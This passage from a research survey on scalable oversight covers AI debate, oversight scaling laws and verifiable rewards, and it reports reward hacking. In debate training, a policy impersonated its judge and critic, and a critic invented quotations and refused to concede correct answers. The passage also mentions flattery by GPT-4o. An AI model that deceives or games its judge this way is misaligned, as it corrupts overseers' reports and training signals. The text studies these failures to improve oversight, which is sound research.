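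An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which a July 2026 revision corrects. The guarantee is also limited to whether the final claim is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can present true evidence in a slanted way, so that the judge reaches the right verdict but misunderstands what it means.

### Do debates make judges more accurate?

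In the early experiments, which used QuALITY, debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Debates of one or two turns between people didn't make judges more accurate, but longer debates worked better. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate between skilled people helped judges more than one-sided advice did, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same for debate between strong language models. In the latter experiments, making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' verdicts. RLHF worsened the verdicts of Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who heard only one side.

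But the judge in these experiments couldn't see the story, and a debater could win by quoting it. Debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge the relevant passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Judges still did somewhat better with debate than with one-sided advice, but not consistently better than when they answered without help.

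One-sided advice is also a weak baseline in most of these studies, because the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' mistakes in the experiments with people occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the proposer defend its own answer rather than an assigned one.

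*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known developments in science and technology, without hiding a text from them. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Across the experiments, 507 people took part.

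| What participants read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Advice from one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with several judges and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and last rows are probably real, but the one on related points could easily be due to chance. Even the first is modest, since guessing would give 50%. The debate group also had more room to improve, because it started below 50% while the advice group started slightly above it. A rater who is right 58% of the time would still give a very noisy training signal, although many such ratings could be useful if the mistakes were independent.

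The language-model judges gained less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just small enough that it could be due to chance. Letting several models discuss the question didn't reliably help. In panels of similar judges, a minority that started out right switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority that started out wrong, so discussion could spread a mistake. The pattern reversed in more varied panels.

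Some judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step and the judge checked the agreement they reached. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse, perhaps because they can learn something from the conflict itself. Agreement also doesn't protect the judge when both advisers make the same mistake.

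### When the gap in ability widens

An oversight method that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the model may fail when the judge is much weaker. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by treating oversight as a contest between two players with Elo ratings, as in chess. They measured how success in four games depends on the players' general ability. They used the results to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain, in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one that, once trusted, supervises a still stronger one.

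They calculated the chance of success for a gap of 400 points in general ability. A chess player with that advantage would expect to score about 91% of the available points.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best by a wide margin, but it would still fail almost half the time, and the estimated success rates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. Smaller gaps in ability between the supervisor and the system at each step should make success more likely. The figures come from games and a theoretical model of them, so they are better evidence that the size of the gap matters than of how often real supervision would fail.

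### Training a model by debate

Most of these experiments measured a single verdict, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early attempt at this, and showed that such training made judges more accurate. A harder test is whether debate stops a policy from learning to exploit its judge.

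Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. Unlike the supervisors in the weak-to-strong experiments, this judge could read an argument before it decided.

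The policy wrote solutions as Alice and criticised them as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. For example, if six votes were in Alice's favour, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The comparison run had no Bob, so the judge read only Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one run that trained on them directly.

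| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the gap between the other two runs. The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, and the policy outperformed it with or without a critic. The critic mainly helped by keeping the policy's accuracy near its peak. Without it, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. This matters when nobody has the correct answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

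In the run without Bob, the critic, Alice learned to exploit the judge by declaring problems flawed and writing comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. After 30% of training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob included, Alice did not use these tactics, though she still took shortcuts.

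Bob also exploited the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. They had to cap his critiques at 150 words, which also limited how well he could explain a subtle mistake. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when the judge rejected them, so by late in training he rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Against a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. A rebuttal from Alice partly made up for the judge's weakness.

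A similar project by Wells and colleagues (2026) also raised accuracy on mathematics, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both results suggest that a policy can improve even when some of the arguments in the debate are dishonest. They don't support the stronger hope that debaters will learn to be honest because honest arguments win.

Kenton and colleagues tested that hope more directly by rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. He improved only slowly. He learned to classify solutions accurately when trained only to do that, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge. A critic may know that an answer is wrong and still fail to convince a weaker judge.

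All of these results come from mathematics problems with one correct final answer and a judge built much like the policy. Kenton and colleagues expect sound arguments to be harder to tell from merely persuasive ones on questions of value or taste, which have no answer key.

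## How far can training go when something other than a rater checks the answer?

Of the models that Kenton and colleagues trained on competition mathematics, the most accurate was the one they trained directly on the correct answers. With a verifiable reward like this, no rater or judge model has to form an opinion of the answer. Training goes as follows:

1. The developer supplies a problem with a known answer or a set of tests.
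2. The policy writes several attempts, each with its final answer in an agreed format.
3. A program gives each attempt a 1 if it passes the check and a 0 if it fails.
4. The learning algorithm makes the attempts that passed more probable and the others less so.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a widely used version. The policy makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the algorithm gives attempt *i* a weight based on how its reward *r<sub>i</sub>* compares with the rest of the group:

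$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has a weight of 1.7 and each failure −0.6. If only one attempt passes, that success has a weight of 3.9, so a rare success changes the policy more than a common one.

The raters' ability no longer limits training, because nobody has to recognise a good attempt. A program with the answer key can mark thousands of attempts correctly, even on questions as hard as GPQA's. The policy gets full credit for a right answer, even if it used a strange method that a rater would have dismissed.

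The policy's own ability matters more, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A policy that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of 16.

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much this method could achieve. For a first model, R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues trained a pretrained model without the usual demonstrations, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They rewarded it only for correct answers and for following the required format.

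During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it went back to check its steps more often. Training didn't directly reward either change, but the pretraining data contained a lot of worked mathematics and code.

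R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, the team added demonstrations and, in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, rewards for being helpful and harmless. They limited these preference rewards to 400 steps because the model could learn to exploit them if training went on longer. The final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers, from 62.1% to 87.6%. Its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, so most of its mathematical ability had come from the earlier stages.

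It is less clear how much of that ability the training created and how much was already in the pretrained model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues, describes conflicting results. In some studies, training made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. In others, longer training let models solve some hard problems they couldn't solve before. Even random rewards have improved some models, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the model learned from having its answers checked.

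### Checks that need no answer key

DeepSeek used about 80,000 reasoning problems, including exam questions, competition problems and logic puzzles. Somebody had to supply an answer or tests for most of them, so Yang and colleagues class such training as direct human supervision, alongside rating answers one by one, even though a program does the scoring. A model trained this way can become more reliable than the people who wrote the problems, but it is trained mainly on problems that someone has already solved.

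Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof automatically if it is written in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks that every step follows from the rules. It doesn't need a reference solution, so it can accept a proof that nobody has found before.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by having a formal proving system check its proofs. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), it started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by interacting with the proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later systems, including DeepSeek Prover V2 and Kimina Prover, also earned rewards when the proof checker Lean accepted their proofs.

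Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone translates a theorem wrongly, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Running out of time on a proof also doesn't show that the statement is false.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points lie on a plane. A row of points gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does better, giving

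$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that this would be true of any arrangement.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many *n*, it constructed arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which specialists had not expected to help with a question about distances in the plane.

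The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that one person ran the model and two other people verified this proof. A group of outside mathematicians also checked it and wrote a companion paper. They could confirm an argument that nobody had found in nearly 80 years, so this is another case in which judging was easier than producing.

We can infer little from the result about which kind of training made it possible. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and gives no further details of its training. Verifiable rewards probably contributed, since they are central to published recipes for reasoning models, but that is a guess. There is no evidence that RLHF was responsible. AlphaProof's training is much better documented, so AlphaProof is stronger evidence of what automatic checks can do.

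### Is human judgement a ceiling?

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, had long argued against relying on human knowledge. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that researchers repeatedly build what people know about chess, Go or speech into their programs, and that this helps at first, but general methods that use more computing power, such as search and learning, eventually do better. Expert systems fit his description of these programs closely, but RLHF fits it only in part, because the model learns from data while people's opinions set the standard.

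Sutton and his former doctoral student David Silver made a related argument in a 2025 essay, which The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presents as a call for systems that improve by acting in the world. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which a rater scores an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They think this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model can't discover strategies that raters undervalue.

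In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that rewards should come from measured results rather than human judgement. A health assistant could learn from changes in a user's sleep and resting heart rate. A recipe assistant could learn from whether people enjoyed a cake made from its recipe, which should teach it more than an expert's opinion of the recipe. They point out that a model trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and that only testing its answers against the world could have corrected it.

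This argument works well for strategies that raters undervalue, but less well for performance in general. The robot learned to do a backflip from raters who could recognise one but couldn't have controlled the movements themselves.

Measured results can mislead too. Silver and Sutton list likes, visits and sales among the possible signals, but training on thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users helped make GPT-4o flatter them. A tutor rewarded for exam results may neglect whatever the exam leaves out. To correct for this, Silver and Sutton propose letting users report how satisfied they are and using those reports to adjust how the system combines its signals. This would need far fewer human judgements than RLHF, but the system would still depend on them.

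### What people still supply

Even with verifiable rewards, people still choose the problems, write the checks and decide which results matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these rewards as removing the need for human feedback, but that is true only of the scoring. OpenAI makes the same point in its announcement: "People choose the problems that matter". Its model worked on unit distances because OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

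Models can choose some of their own training tasks. Yang and colleagues describe a system called Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself programming tasks and a Python interpreter checks the solutions. The model also earns a reward for setting tasks it can learn from. Another system pairs a model that proposes conjectures with one that tries to prove them. People still set the goals and limits, and the generated tasks can be invalid, too easy or too similar.

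Writing a check resembles knowledge engineering more than rating does, because someone has to state in advance what counts as success. As in knowledge engineering, the author may leave something out. For example, when programs only had to pass two simple tests in training, they became better at passing students' tests but hardly better at the task.

Yang and colleagues report that a check that accepts wrong answers generally does more harm than one that rejects right ones. A policy that loses credit for some correct answers tends to learn more slowly, but one that learns to get wrong answers accepted reliably can stop improving or collapse.

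Even a perfect check may measure the wrong thing. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made this complaint in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

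Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for finding new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them. The medallists fear that companies competing to announce solutions will leave no time for this. The problem they describe resembles overoptimization, but a better proof checker wouldn't fix it because the proofs are already correct.

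The unit distance result partly supports them. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* said that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample, and that the model had used existing tools in a seemingly new way. But in the companion paper, Thomas Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better, and answered with "a moderated yes". He thought the result showed that number theory had more to offer the subject than they had suspected.

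Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. They came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. The disagreement is about what mathematics is for, and neither side thinks a program could settle it.

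### Which tasks have a check?

Yang and colleagues' survey shows how unevenly automatic checks cover the work people want from AI.

| Task | Available check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a short answer | Comparison with the known answer | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Programming | Running tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Formal proof | Lean or a similar program | A wrong translation of the problem |
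| Games | The result or score | Tricks that the rules fail to forbid |
| Instructions with some exact requirements | A program for those requirements, a model for the rest | Whatever the model misjudges |
| Creative writing and open-ended advice | None; people's preferences, or models that apply human standards | Flaws that people overlook or reward |

Answers on the same subject can differ in whether a program can check them. Lean can check a proof written in its own language exactly, but the same proof in ordinary prose needs a reader. DeepSeek later trained a model to judge prose proofs for correctness, completeness and rigour, so training again relied on a learned judge with human standards. If a user asks for a friendly email of under 100 words, a program can count the words but can't settle whether the tone is friendly.

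### Training on a model's own consistency

For tasks with no check, a developer might still avoid raters by basing the reward on the model's own answers. The simplest way is to ask the model the same question many times and reward the most common answer. This fails when the most common answer is wrong, just as training on ratings fails when raters share a mistake. Yang and colleagues report that models trained on their own majority votes can improve at first and then collapse.

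Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried a more careful approach called internal coherence maximization. It looks for a set of labels that make sense together according to the pretrained model, and gives each possible set *D* a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label *y<sub>i</sub>* for an example *x<sub>i</sub>* from all the other examples and their labels. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and α sets the relative weight of the sum and *I*(*D*).

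Suppose one example claims that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another claims that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. If the first is marked true, the model will predict that the second is true as well. Marking both false fits the model's concept of harmlessness less well and gets a lower score, even though the two labels don't contradict each other.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search builds up the set gradually:

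1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and let the model label it in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, usually reject it, and become stricter as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on labels from outside.

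| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (one rater per pair) | 68.0% |

The last row is the closest to RLHF. The "correct" choice in that test was the majority view of four raters, and the model learned to predict that view slightly better from its own labels than from single raters' choices. This doesn't show that the model judged better than people in general.

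The blog posts show more clearly that a model can exceed people, because the correct answers came from the bloggers' own details. Five recruited people got about 60% right, and prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability. The task was useful for the experiment because the model had learned patterns in pretraining that people don't notice.

Wen and colleagues also tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one reward model on the pretrained model's own labels for 5,000 pairs of answers, and another on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. They then trained an assistant using each reward model. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, perhaps because the human labels were especially good in those two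 areas. An Anthropic production reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison doesn't show which one people would have preferred.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. The most coherent set of labels is the one to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole, and preferring it discourages the model from fitting accidental patterns. But those probabilities come from the pretraining data, so a mistake that runs consistently through that data could be as coherent as the truth. The result on true and false claims is encouraging because that test consists of common misconceptions, although Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test in pretraining.

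The method also fails when the model has no indication of the standard it should apply. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. The model's labels were no better than guesses. The researchers therefore expect people to keep writing the principles a model should follow and checking that it interprets them as intended.
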